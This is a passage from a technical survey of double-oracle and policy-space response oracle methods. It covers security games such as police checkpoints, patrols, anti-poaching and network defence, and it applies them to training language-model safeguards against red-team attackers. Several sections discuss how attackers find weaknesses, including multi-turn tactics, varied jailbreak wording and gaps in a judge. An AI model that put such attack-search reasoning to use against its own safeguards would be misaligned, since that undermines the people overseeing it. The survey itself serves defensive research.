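RANGER, an older method, avoided the long list of placements by computing only how often each road should have a checkpoint. It estimated the chance of catching an attacker by adding up these probabilities along the route, which overstates the chance when a route can have two checkpoints at once. In one example, three parallel roads lead from the entry point to a target worth 1, a single road leads on from there to a target worth 2, and the defender has two checkpoints. RANGER covers each parallel road with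 probability 3/5 and the last road with probability 1/5. By its estimate, an attacker bound for the second target is caught 4/5 of the time and gains 0.4 on average. But whenever there is a checkpoint on the last road, the other is on a parallel road, so both are sometimes on the same route, and the attacker can actually gain at least 0.53. The best mixture of whole placements limits the gain to 0.44.

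The double-oracle algorithm works with whole placements and whole routes. The defender's oracle receives the attacker's current mixture, in which route $P_j$ has probability $y_j$ and leads to a target worth $T_j$. It solves

$$\max_{\lambda,\,z}\; \sum_j y_j T_j z_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_j \le \sum_{e\in P_j}\lambda_e,\qquad \sum_e \lambda_e \le k,\qquad \lambda_e\in\{0,1\},\qquad 0\le z_j\le 1$$

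Here $\lambda_e$ is 1 if road *e* gets a checkpoint, and $z_j$ can be 1 only if at least one checkpoint lies on route *j*. The program thus picks the *k* roads where checkpoints block the most valuable share of the attacker's traffic.

The attacker's oracle receives the defender's mixture, in which placement *i* has probability $x_i$. For each target of value *T* it looks for the route *P* that maximises

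$$T\sum_i x_i\,\big(1-b_i(P)\big)$$

where $b_i(P)$ is 1 if placement *i* has a checkpoint anywhere on the route, and 0 otherwise. Further constraints make the chosen roads join up into a route. The oracle solves one such program per target and keeps the best result.

Jain and colleagues prove that both problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. McMahan and colleagues' robot problem was easier because the penalties added up cell by cell, so a shortest-path algorithm could minimise the total. Here one checkpoint ends the attack, so the danger of a road depends on which other roads the route has already used. General-purpose integer-programming solvers can still find the optimum on networks of moderate size. The table gives the average time in seconds on a desktop computer for maps of southern Mumbai.

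| Checkpoints | 45 junctions | 129 junctions | 252 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 17 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 33 | 626 |
| 3 | 23 | 486 | 2,014 |
| 4 | 33 | 3,140 | 34,345 |

The largest case, with about 10¹⁰ placements and at least 10¹² routes, took nine and a half hours. Its full matrix would not fit in any computer's memory. On the 45-junction maps, RANGER returned a suboptimal defence in 90% of trials, with an average loss of 215 when the average target was worth 500. Even so, four checkpoints are few for a police force that can deploy tens of them, and Jain and colleagues wrote that their method needed more work before Mumbai could use it. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* reports that a later double-oracle algorithm, SNARES, found an optimal strategy for a Mumbai network of 9,503 junctions and 20,416 roads. SNARES saves time by using fast heuristics to look for a better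 reply, not necessarily the best one.

### Moving patrols and realistic targets

*Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) models moving patrols rather than fixed checkpoints. The defender and attacker each choose a path through a graph whose layers are successive moments in time. If the attacker pays a fine at each encounter, as a speeding driver might, a linear program finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, because expected fines add up and depend only on how often each player uses each edge. If the first encounter ends the game, even computing a best response is NP-hard.

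A small example from the paper shows why the frequencies are no longer enough. An attacker moves twice, each time along an upper or a lower edge, while the defender chooses once whether to guard the upper edges or the lower ones. In the only equilibrium, the attacker goes up both times or down both times, each with probability one half. An attacker who gets through the first upper edge knows that the defender is guarding the lower ones, and should go up again. A learned policy whose only input is the current position cannot play this way, because its choice can't depend on how the attacker got there.

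Černý and colleagues wrote both oracles as integer programs and compared the double-oracle algorithm with a linear program for the whole game. On a map of Lower Manhattan with 87 junctions, the linear program failed to solve modestly sized games within the six-hour limit, while the double-oracle algorithm solved them. Stopping each oracle after one second made the algorithm up to about three times faster. The largest map, with 721 junctions, was of the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. In that game, one side moves supplies to the front and the other tries to intercept them.

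Map size often mattered less than the map's structure and the values of the targets. In an anti-poaching game set in Minnewaska State Park in New York, giving the players more time enlarged the game but sometimes made it faster to solve, because the extra time let the poacher reach a spot with so many animals that going there was almost always best.

That sensitivity matters because researchers rarely have real target values. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, note that the values behind deployed security games, such as patrols at Los Angeles airport, are unavailable to most algorithm developers, who often test on random payoffs instead. Random payoffs can make a game trivial. Suppose the defender openly commits to one of *n* options and the attacker then chooses its own best reply. If both players' payoffs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the attacker's reply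 to each option gives the defender a random payoff too. The defender picks the option with the highest payoff and expects 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or about 0.99 with 100 options, so the attacker hardly affects the result. This calculation requires payoffs that are not opposed, but Krever and colleagues also found degenerate solutions in random zero-sum games and on real maps with random target values.

GUARD therefore builds its games from public data. Its anti-poaching games use 3,183 recorded positions of six elephants in Cameroon. Its infrastructure games use 23,607 sites in and around New York City, with census figures to estimate how many people an attack would affect. The data are still only a proxy for what a real attacker wants, but they pose a harder and more realistic problem than random numbers do.

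### Learning where to start the search

An airport or a police force must solve a similar game again whenever threats and costs change. Jain and colleagues tried starting the algorithm from sensible placements, for example around the targets, but saw no significant speedup. *CAP-DO* learns its starting strategies from games it has already solved. In its largest test games, the defender inspects three of 40 targets and the attacker strikes three, so each has 9,880 options. The options stay the same from game to game, while target values, inspection costs and detection rates change.

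For each solved game, CAP-DO labels an option useful if an oracle added it or if it has positive probability in the final equilibrium. It trains one model per player to rank options by these labels. In each new game, it starts with the top 50 options for each player and then runs the ordinary double-oracle algorithm. CAP-DO accepts a solution only when the gap between the upper and lower bounds, checked against all options, is at most 5% of the payoff scale.

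With 40 targets and at most three rounds of additions, CAP-DO certified 90.7% of 150 test games, compared with 52.7% for a hand-written starting rule. With 30 targets, CAP-DO certified 88.0%, the hand-written rule 74.0%, and the ordinary algorithm with a small generic start 0.7%. With up to ten rounds, CAP-DO certified every game.

In games with 16 targets, *CAP-DO* also tests a defender that trusts the ranked options and skips the final check. With the simpler of two ranking models, the 95th percentile of exploitability was 0.102 of the payoff scale without the check and 0.010 with it. A trained model can therefore speed up the search without weakening the guarantee, as long as exact oracles still make the final check. CAP-DO's oracles are exact because they score all 9,880 options one by one, which would be infeasible with 10¹² routes. Its test games are also synthetic and closely resemble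 the training games, so the speed-up may be smaller against different kinds of threats.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* uses an exact oracle only for the attackers, who choose among three scripted ways of reaching a flag. The defenders all follow one fixed rule, such as heading for the nearest attacker, and their oracle chooses a *visibility profile*, which sets the parts of the map each defender can see. Hiding part of the map can make a defender hold a useful position instead of chasing an attacker. There are too many profiles to list, so the oracle trains a neural network to choose one.

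On a 200-junction street map, two attackers made an average of 1.40 captures with full visibility, 1.49 with randomly chosen profiles and 0.65 with the computed profiles, over ten random starting positions. The improvement holds for the three scripted attackers. In one run examined closely, each attacker immediately received the largest weight in the attackers' mixture on entering the restricted game, which suggests that the profiles had overfitted to the earlier attackers. The paper acknowledges this overfitting and leaves tests against other attackers to future work.

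### Learned oracles in computer networks

In network defence, both players usually act over many steps without seeing everything the other does. A pure strategy is then a complete policy for reacting to observations, and reinforcement learning replaces the integer program as the oracle. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) used learned oracles for both attacker and defender to prioritize security alerts.

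*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019) applies the same approach to ten servers. The attacker probes servers to take them over. A first probe succeeds about 5% of the time and a tenth about 39%, because each failed probe gives the attacker information. The defender can reinstall a server, which erases the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven steps. The defender often can't tell a safe server from one the attacker already controls, because probing stops in both cases. Each oracle therefore also takes the time since the last probe as an input.

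Eghtesad and colleagues started with four scripted attackers and five scripted defenders. Each oracle call trained a small network for about an hour and a half, and the payoffs settled after about four calls per side. The game is not zero-sum, because probing lowers the attacker's payoff without raising the defender's, so different starting strategies could in principle lead to equilibria with different payoffs. In practice, the defender's payoff varied little, ranging from 87.3 to 88.7 in runs that began with the scripted strategies and from 88.9 to 90.2 in runs that began with both sides doing nothing.

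The equilibrium defence earned slightly less than a simple scripted rule against each of the four scripted attackers. It earned between 87.8 and 97.5, while the rule, which reinstalls any server with too many recent probes or with none for a while, earned between 88.8 and 98.2. This doesn't count heavily against the equilibrium defence, because it is designed for the worst case and needn't win against weak attackers. But all four attackers were in the starting set, so the comparison doesn't test how the defence copes with unfamiliar ones.

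Larger networks add another difficulty, because a player may act on any subset of the devices at each step. Lanier and Vorobeychik's *CyGym* (2025) introduced DOAR, an oracle that searches combinations of actions using a learned estimate of their value. Their *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) presents MetaDOAR, which adds a small neural network that first selects a few devices to consider. The number selected grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so on 10,000 devices the oracle searches over only four at each step.

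Discarding the other devices can remove the best action. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if the resulting loss is at most Δ at any one step, the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. They use γ = 0.99, which makes the bound 100Δ. The proof also assumes perfect value estimates.

Lanier and Vorobeychik compared MetaDOAR with DOAR and five other learning methods on networks of 10 to 10,000 devices. MetaDOAR had the highest average score at every size. With 1,000 devices it scored 0.140 per device against 0.070 for DOAR, though with ten devices its lead over the next method was well within the margin of error. These results come from two training runs per method. More seriously, the score is the average utility of the players in equilibrium. In a strictly zero-sum game the attacker's and defender's utilities would always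 average zero, so a high score cannot show that the defender is hard to exploit. They did not test the defender against attackers from outside the solved game.

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) compares a defender trained against a mixture of the attackers found so far with one trained against only the latest attacker, a method called iterated best response. In the game, attacker and defender compete for control of a resource, such as a server or a password. Either can seize it or check who holds it, and checking deducts less from the player's reward. Neither sees the other's moves without checking. Against the scripted attackers used in training, the mixture-trained defender earned an average reward of 31 and the other earned 23. Against attackers absent from training, the rewards were 32 and 14.

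The gap more than doubled on unfamiliar attackers, as one would expect if latest-attack training had fitted its defender to a narrow range of opponents. But these attackers were also scripted, and none had been trained to beat this defender, so the result is evidence of better generalisation but does not measure exploitability.

### Why these games could be solved

The strongest results in this field use exact oracles and depend on knowing the payoffs. On Mumbai's roads, the rules determine who wins when a given route meets a given placement, so no experiment is needed. In some other security games, the payoffs have to be estimated. Tang (2018), in *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion*, studied a defender who chooses which people or computers to monitor for a deliberately spread infection. The exact probability of detecting the infection in time is too hard to compute, so the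 algorithm estimates it by sampling. Small errors are tolerable. *CAP-DO* proves that if every payoff is off by at most δ, the gap between the bounds for a given pair of strategies changes by at most 2δ. If attack success rates are measured to within two percentage points, a solution that seems exact could have a true gap of four points. A judge that consistently misses one type of harmful answer could cause a much larger error.

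Exact oracles also need a complete description of the possible attacks. A map and a few constraints can define 10¹² routes without listing them, which lets a solver prove that it has found the best one. The proof does not cover routes that the map leaves out, such as a railway line that an attacker could walk along. No comparable set of constraints describes which prompts will work on a language model, so a red-teaming oracle cannot prove that it has found the best attack.

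The defender in physical and network security games can randomise in secret, as the equilibrium guarantee requires. Police can draw a new placement every morning, and an attacker who guesses it wrong can be caught, which ends the attack, whereas someone attacking a language model can usually send another prompt after one fails.

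## Policy-space response oracles and the choice of training opponents

Researchers in network defence used reinforcement learning to train best responses they could not compute exactly. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) had already generalised this approach as *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which uses reinforcement learning as the oracle and estimates payoffs by simulation. A PSRO user can train each new policy against the equilibrium of the restricted game, as double oracle does, or against any other weighting of the policies found so far.

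### The loop with trained policies

PSRO keeps a population of trained policies for each side and a table of average payoffs for every pair of opposing policies. A solver uses the table to compute a mixture of each side's policies, and each side then trains a new policy against the other's mixture.

```
start with one policy per side and estimate its payoff
set both opponent mixtures to uniform
repeat until the budget runs out:
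    for each side:
        create a new policy
        for many episodes:
            draw an opponent from the other side's mixture
            play one episode and update the new policy
        add the new policy to this side's population
    simulate every pair missing from the payoff table
    compute new opponent mixtures from the table
return both populations and the final mixtures
```

In red-teaming, an episode would be one attack attempt, and the table would hold attack success rates like those in the invented matrix. Because the old policies stay frozen while a new one trains, they act as part of a fixed environment, and any single-player reinforcement-learning method can serve as the oracle.

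Lanctot and colleagues tried three solvers. One of them, *projected replicator dynamics*, raises the weight of every policy that does better than its side's current average. If $a_{ij}$ is the success rate of attack *j* against safeguard *i*, the attacker's weights change at the rate

$$\frac{dy_j}{dt} = y_j\Big(\sum_i x_i a_{ij} - x^{T}Ay\Big)$$

and the defender's weights follow the same rule with the sign reversed. After each small step, the solver moves the weights to the nearest mixture that gives every policy a minimum probability, which is a constant γ divided by the number of policies.

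### What a round costs

When each side has *M* policies after a round, the two new ones appear in 2*M* − 1 pairs in the table. With *K* episodes per pair, the round requires two training runs and (2*M* − 1)*K* simulated episodes. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the number of simulated episodes with *N* players, $(M^N-(M-1)^N)K$. In its example, four players have ten policies each and every combination gets 1,000 episodes, so the round takes about 3.44 million simulated episodes, compared with around 10,000 to train one best response. With two players and the same settings, the round takes only 19,000 simulated episodes.

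Even with two players, filling in the payoff table eventually takes more episodes than training. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), McAleer, Wang and colleagues simulated 3,000 episodes of Leduc poker per pair of policies and trained each best response for 100,000. At those settings, once each side has 34 policies, simulating the pairs added in each round takes more episodes than training both best responses. Fewer simulations per pair make the table less accurate. The standard error of an attack success rate is at most 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 attempts, but can reach 5 points with 100.

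Some variants avoid the separate simulations by setting the weights from results recorded during training. These results are partly out of date because the new policy was weaker in earlier episodes. Liu and colleagues also set their weights this way, and they use the recorded results to rank the opponents roughly. They keep a fixed number of active opponents and, when the set is full, drop one from the lowest-ranked group for each new policy. This leaves more training episodes for each remaining opponent. They report significantly lower exploitability than with existing methods, although a defender that drops old attackers could become vulnerable to them again.

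### Overfitting to a training partner

A policy that trains with one partner can come to depend on that partner's habits. To measure this, Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, in which an agent sees only part of a map and scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. The agents learned independently, each treating the other as part of its environment. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and then swapped partners between runs. If $\bar{D}$ is the average reward of agents that trained together and $\bar{O}$ that of agents from separate runs, the proportional loss is

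$$R = \frac{\bar{D}-\bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

Lanctot and colleagues call the effect *joint-policy correlation*. They compared independent learners with *deep cognitive hierarchies*, a parallel approximation of PSRO that trains a preset number of levels (ten in this case) at the same time, each against a mixture of lower levels.

| Laser-tag map | Loss, independent learners | Loss, mixture from the hierarchy | Loss, top level of the hierarchy alone |
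|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Middle | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Largest | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

(The average rewards listed for the middle map imply losses of 60.7% and 13.1% for the first two columns, which is still a large reduction.) On the largest map, training in the hierarchy slightly lowered agents' reward with familiar partners, from 20.15 to 18.72, but raised their reward with unfamiliar ones from 5.71 to 15.90. In two other games, where agents needed little coordination, even independent learners lost no more than 2.2%.

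This cross-play test gives good evidence that training against a mixture reduces overfitting to one partner. It is weaker evidence about exploitability. The reward adds up both players' points, so the test does not treat the game as zero-sum, and the unfamiliar partners had not trained to beat these agents. The last column, which matters to a defender who wants to deploy one network instead of a mixture, shows that the top-level policy generalised worse than the mixture on two maps but slightly better on the largest.

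### The opponent mixture is a setting

Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in the weights they give to the opponent's policies.

| Opponent mixture | Method |
|---|---|
| All weight on the newest finished policy | Latest-attack training |
| All weight on the policy still in training | Self-play |
| Equal weight on every finished policy | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium weights of the restricted game | Double oracle |

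The choice of training opponents also affects what happens when a training run returns a poor reply. At one point in the earlier run on the invented matrix, the defender had D1 and D2, the attacker had A1 and A2, and the best new attack was A3. Suppose the attacker's training returns the crude attack A4 instead. In latest-attack training, the defender now trains only against A4, and since D1, D2 and D3 all concede 0.3 to it, the defender has no reason to prefer any of them. With equal weights, A4 takes up a third of the defender's training but doesn't change which safeguard does best. Equilibrium weighting gives A4 zero weight, because its success rate of 0.3 is below the restricted value of 0.31. The next attacker then trains against the same defence and has another chance to find A3.

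Equilibrium weights filter out failed runs only if the table is accurate. If the simulations put A4 at 0.32 against both safeguards, an ordinary sampling error with 1,000 attempts per pair, the equilibrium would give A4 all the weight, and the defender would again train against A4 alone. Equal weights would not change, because they do not depend on the table.

Weighting opponents equally has the drawback of spending training on weak ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* explains why an agent learns so little from them. If the chance of winning depends on the difference in ratings, as in chess, it is almost 100% against a much weaker opponent, and a small improvement hardly changes it, so the learning signal nearly vanishes.

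Lanctot and colleagues also warn that a best response to an equilibrium may play badly in situations the equilibrium never reaches. Their minimum probability is a compromise that keeps every old opponent in training. With ten policies, γ = 0.4 reserves at least 4% of the training episodes for each. In Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest NashConv of the values they tried, while γ = 0.1 performed best against fixed opponents. Wang and colleagues note that implementations rarely solve the restricted game exactly anyway, and that one solver is designed to stop at a set level of regret.

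The mixture used in training can also differ from the one finally played, though *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard PSRO typically uses a single solver for both. Results from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* suggest that the final mixture can matter as much as the training opponents. In one of its test games, Colonel Blotto, two players each spread ten coins over three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. Training against an equally weighted mixture of opponents and training against an equilibrium mixture gave similar results, and both did much better than the final agent from self-play. But when the researchers kept every agent from self-play and compared whole populations, each mixed at equilibrium, self-play came out slightly ahead of both. In the other test game, self-play was still the worst,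 but by a smaller margin. A fair test of latest-attack training should therefore let the defender keep its old safeguards too.

### Why populations need variety

The same paper proves that every symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each result depends only on the difference between the two agents' ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins and losses average out to zero. When the cyclic part is large, no single agent is best, and a population improves by covering more of the ways to win.

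Simply counting agents does not measure this coverage, since several may be near copies. The paper instead defines *effective diversity*. Let $\varphi_{ij}$ be the payoff of agent *i* against agent *j*, positive if *i* wins, and let $p_i$ be the equilibrium weight of agent *i*, with the weights spread as evenly as possible when there are several equilibria. Then

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(\varphi_{ij}, 0)$$

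For rock, paper and scissors with payoffs of 1 and −1, each weight is 1/3 and three of the nine ordered pairs are wins, so *d* = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves *d* unchanged because the two copies split the weight the single copy had. If one agent beats all the others, it has all the weight and *d* is zero. A defender would like to find such a dominant policy, so low diversity is not a flaw in a population that contains one.

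To increase effective diversity, the paper proposes *rectified Nash*. Each agent with positive equilibrium weight trains only against opponents it already beats or ties with, in proportion to their equilibrium weights. This is meant to make specialists better at what they already do well. Training rock against paper would make rock more like scissors, leaving the population less diverse. In both test games, rectified Nash produced stronger populations than self-play or training against the population with equal or equilibrium weights.

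However, ignoring weaknesses can stop the search too early. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) show this in *Pipeline PSRO* by adding a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others by 2/5 of a point. Starting from rock, the algorithm adds paper and then scissors. Rock then trains against an even mix of rock and scissors. Rock earns 1/2 against this mix and the fourth strategy only 2/5, so the oracle returns rock again. The same happens with paper and scissors, and the algorithm stops without finding the fourth strategy. An ordinary best response to the three-way equilibrium would have found it, because the fourth strategy earns 2/5 there while the other three earn zero. Rectified Nash also rarely converged in the paper's tests on random games.

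A milder approach is to keep the usual opponent mixture and add a novelty bonus to the oracle's reward. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of diversity the bonus could measure. Behavioural diversity is variation in what policies do, and response diversity is variation in their results across opponents. Two jailbreaks that use different wording but succeed against exactly the same safeguards would differ in behaviour but not in response.

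*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) proves that its diversity-seeking oracle strictly enlarges the range of payoffs that mixtures of the population can produce. Liu and colleagues object that a wider range does not necessarily bring the population closer to an equilibrium of the full game. A novelty bonus also rewards the oracle for attacks that are different as well as strong, so a large bonus could leave a defender training against unusual but harmless opponents.

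### The spinning-top hypothesis

The population size needed depends on how many strategies form cycles at a given level of skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing overall strength and width the amount of cycling. Such a game has few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but an enormous number of strategies in between that beat one another in cycles.

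They prove that such cycles exist by treating early moves as signals. Two players can use their opening moves to show which strategies they are following, and the player whose strategy is supposed to lose can then lose on purpose. The longer a game stays undecided, the more strategies the players can signal. In tic-tac-toe they can signal 47, so any pattern of wins, draws and losses among 47 strategies occurs somewhere in the game. Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These are mostly weak strategies that sensible people wouldn't play, but a learning algorithm could move from one to another.

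A simplified model shows why population size matters. Suppose a game's strategies fall into layers, where cycles occur only within a layer and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Each new policy must beat every member of the current population, and it then replaces one of them. A population smaller than its layer can keep cycling within it, but only a strategy from a higher layer can beat a population that fills its layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this procedure converges if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies.

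*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested the idea on records of human games. Stronger cycling was associated with a need for larger populations, although the smallest population that worked did not always match the size of the largest group of cycling strategies. The hypothesis is about games with a wide range of playing styles that matter less as skill increases, and it is unclear whether attacks on language models have this structure. If they do, a defender would need its largest population midway through training and could use fewer opponents later.

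### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained a *league* of agents with different roles and a different mixture of opponents for each role. The main agents played against themselves and past members of the league, with more matches against opponents that tended to beat them. *Main exploiters* trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and *league exploiters* trained to find weaknesses shared across the league. Frozen copies of the exploiters then became opponents for the main agents.

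A main exploiter is thus an oracle trained against the newest policy, as in latest-attack training, while the main agents train against a broad mixture. Czarnecki and colleagues mention AlphaStar's exploiters as an example of reinforcement learning satisfying a narrow objective with a strategy that is itself easy to exploit. That is harmless in a training opponent, which doesn't have to be good overall. A red-teaming attacker likewise only has to find a weakness in the safeguard. However, the league has no convergence guarantee, and its success in StarCraft does not show which of its parts were necessary.

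### When exploitability rises between rounds

Double oracle converges in finite games, but its strategies can become more exploitable along the way. McAleer, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a symmetric game of three strategies. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by one point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by two points, and strategies 1 and 3 tie. If both players start with strategy 1, each can gain one point by switching to strategy 2, so the NashConv is 2. After both add strategy 2, the equilibrium of the restricted game is to always play it. Each player can now gain two points by switching to strategy 3, so the NashConv rises to 4. In a larger version with nine strategies, double oracle became more exploitable in every round except the last. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that there is no limit to how far PSRO's exploitability may rise before it converges.

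*Anytime double oracle* changes how each player weights its own population. Each player chooses the mixture with the best worst-case payoff against every strategy in the full game, including strategies the opponent has not found yet. In the example, a player with strategies 1 and 2 would use them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Strategies 2 and 3 each gain 2/3 of a point against this mixture, so the NashConv falls to 4/3. The worst case never gets worse from one round to the next, because a player with a larger population can still use the old mixture.

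Finding this mixture takes a lot of computation because it requires best responses from outside the population. *Anytime PSRO* approximates it by training one opponent continuously while the population's weights adjust to that opponent. The guarantee no longer holds, because the opponent in training may be far from a true best response. In McAleer and colleagues' experiments with neural networks, Anytime PSRO progressed more smoothly than PSRO on Leduc poker and had lower exploitability on Goofspiel, a larger card game. In a game with continuous actions, PSRO needed about five million episodes to become as hard to exploit as a randomly initialised network. Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO throughout.

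According to Liu and colleagues, *Self-Play PSRO* adds two policies per round: a best response to the anytime mixture and a best response to the opponent's most recently added policy. It therefore trains against both a broad mixture of opponents and the latest attack, but requires more training.

A developer who trains safeguards on a fixed budget will almost certainly stop before convergence, so the quality of the safeguards from intermediate rounds matters more than the final guarantee. When training stops, PSRO's latest safeguard could be easier to exploit than one from several rounds earlier, and the developer would not see this in the payoff table because the table would not include the damaging attack.

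### Training several policies at once

Each round of PSRO must finish before the next can start. Training several policies against the same mixture helps only if random variation makes them different, and McAleer, Fox and colleagues found it only slightly better than ordinary PSRO. Deep cognitive hierarchies train all levels at once, but the lower levels keep changing, which disrupts the levels above. In random games, these hierarchies almost never converged unless the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate.

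*Pipeline PSRO* trains several policies in parallel but freezes them one at a time. The lowest active policy trains only against frozen policies, while each higher one trains against the equilibrium of all the policies below it, including those still learning. When the lowest active policy stops improving, the method freezes it and moves on to the next one up, which is already partly trained. With exact oracles, this gives the same guarantee as double oracle, because every policy finishes its training against a fixed equilibrium.

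In Leduc poker with three parallel workers, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as the simple parallel version. In Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of around $10^{50}$ nodes, Pipeline PSRO won 71% of its games on average against four existing programs after 820,000 episodes. That is a modest test, because existing programs could not beat even intermediate human players.

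### Games with many decisions

PSRO draws one complete policy at the start of a game and follows it to the end. This becomes inefficient when a good player needs to randomise at many points. In *XDO*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) give an example with two separate games of rock-paper-scissors. The first player picks which one to play, and both players know the choice before they move. The second player has nine pure strategies, one for each pair of planned moves. PSRO with exact oracles added all nine in 122 of 150 trials. With ten such games to choose from, the second player would have $3^{10}$ = 59,049 pure strategies, although it would still choose among three moves in whichever game was picked.

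XDO (*extensive-form double oracle*) builds its restricted game from individual moves. At each decision point, a player may use any move that some policy in its population would make there. If one policy plays rock in both games and another plays paper in both, the player can choose rock in one and paper in the other without training a third policy. XDO needs at most as many rounds as there are *information states*, the situations a player can tell apart, whereas the bound for PSRO grows exponentially with that number. In Leduc poker, PSRO was more exploitable after 150 rounds than XDO was after seven.

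Each round of XDO takes more work because its restricted game is larger. XDO also halves its error tolerance as it runs, so later rounds take much longer to solve. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) shows that the total number of samples can therefore still be exponential in the worst case.

Attacks over a long conversation have a similar structure. Without training any new policies, an attacker that could switch between learned tactics after each reply would have many more options than one that picks a tactic at the start. A payoff table that includes only attackers that use one tactic throughout would miss these combinations.

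### Language models that write strategies as code

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning is hard to inspect and may need millions of training games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a Python program written by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contains the game's rules and either the current opponents' code or a description of how they play. The model writes a program intended to beat them, and that program joins the population. *COvolve* (2026) uses a similar loop in which language models write both policies and environments, and *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses one to discover problem-solving programs.

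Hennes and colleagues compared three versions of the oracle. The simplest accepts the first program. The second asks for up to ten revisions if the program loses to the opponent mixture. The third uses AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly modifies the best programs. After 20 rounds, they tested the final mixtures in both games. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixtures played matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs, mostly from past competitions. In Leduc poker, they played matches of 100 hands against three fixed players. The table shows average winnings and the loss to the most damaging opponent.

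| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors, average | Rock-paper-scissors, worst loss | Leduc, average | Leduc, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Up to ten revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

A stronger oracle lowered the worst loss in both games. In rock-paper-scissors, AlphaEvolve also had the lowest average winnings, probably because weak opponents drop out of the equilibrium mixture and the search is no longer rewarded for exploiting them. The reinforcement-learning baseline is not demanding, since random play would break even on average. The worst losses are only lower bounds on exploitability, because no test opponent was trained against these mixtures. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's training data probably included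 strategies for such well-known games.

Information about the opponents made the biggest difference. Without it, first-attempt programs won 135.3 on average at rock-paper-scissors, but their worst loss was 614.2. Showing the model the five opponents with the highest equilibrium weights generally worked better than showing it only those above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the minimum-weight rule left only that opponent in the prompt and the model wrote a narrow counter to it. In those rounds, training against the equilibrium was effectively the same as training against the latest attack.

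## Latest-attack training against equilibrium in classifiers, robot control and Go

### A weight that changes sign every round

The linear-classifier game of Balcan and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and numerical features that are independent within each class. A feature averages μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The attacker may shift each feature by up to ε in either direction. A feature is *non-robust* if |μ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then push its average to zero or past it.

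If a feature averages μ = 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, a classifier trained on clean data gives it a positive weight. The best response for an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.02 is to lower the feature by 0.02 in every positive example and raise it by 0.02 in every negative one. This swaps the two averages, so the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then reverses its shift.

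| Round | Weight under attack | Shift of positive examples | New average of positive examples | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |

The attacker starts from the original data each time, so the averages alternate between −0.01 and 0.03 for as long as training continues. Each attack that defeats the old classifier makes the feature look useful to the next one. (Strictly, the theorem also allows a weight to become zero for a round.)

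This would do little harm if the classifier hardly used such features. Balcan and colleagues therefore study data with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability *p* and its opposite otherwise, while the weak features have averages between zero and ε. They prove that latest-attack training never converges if ε is more than twice the average of every weak feature, the variances are bounded, there are enough weak features, and the penalty on large weights is big enough.

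The proof has two steps. A weight that changes sign must move by at least its own size, so if $w^{(t)}$ is the list of weights after round *t*,

$$\|w^{(t+1)}-w^{(t)}\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{weak}} \big(w_j^{(t)}\big)^2$$

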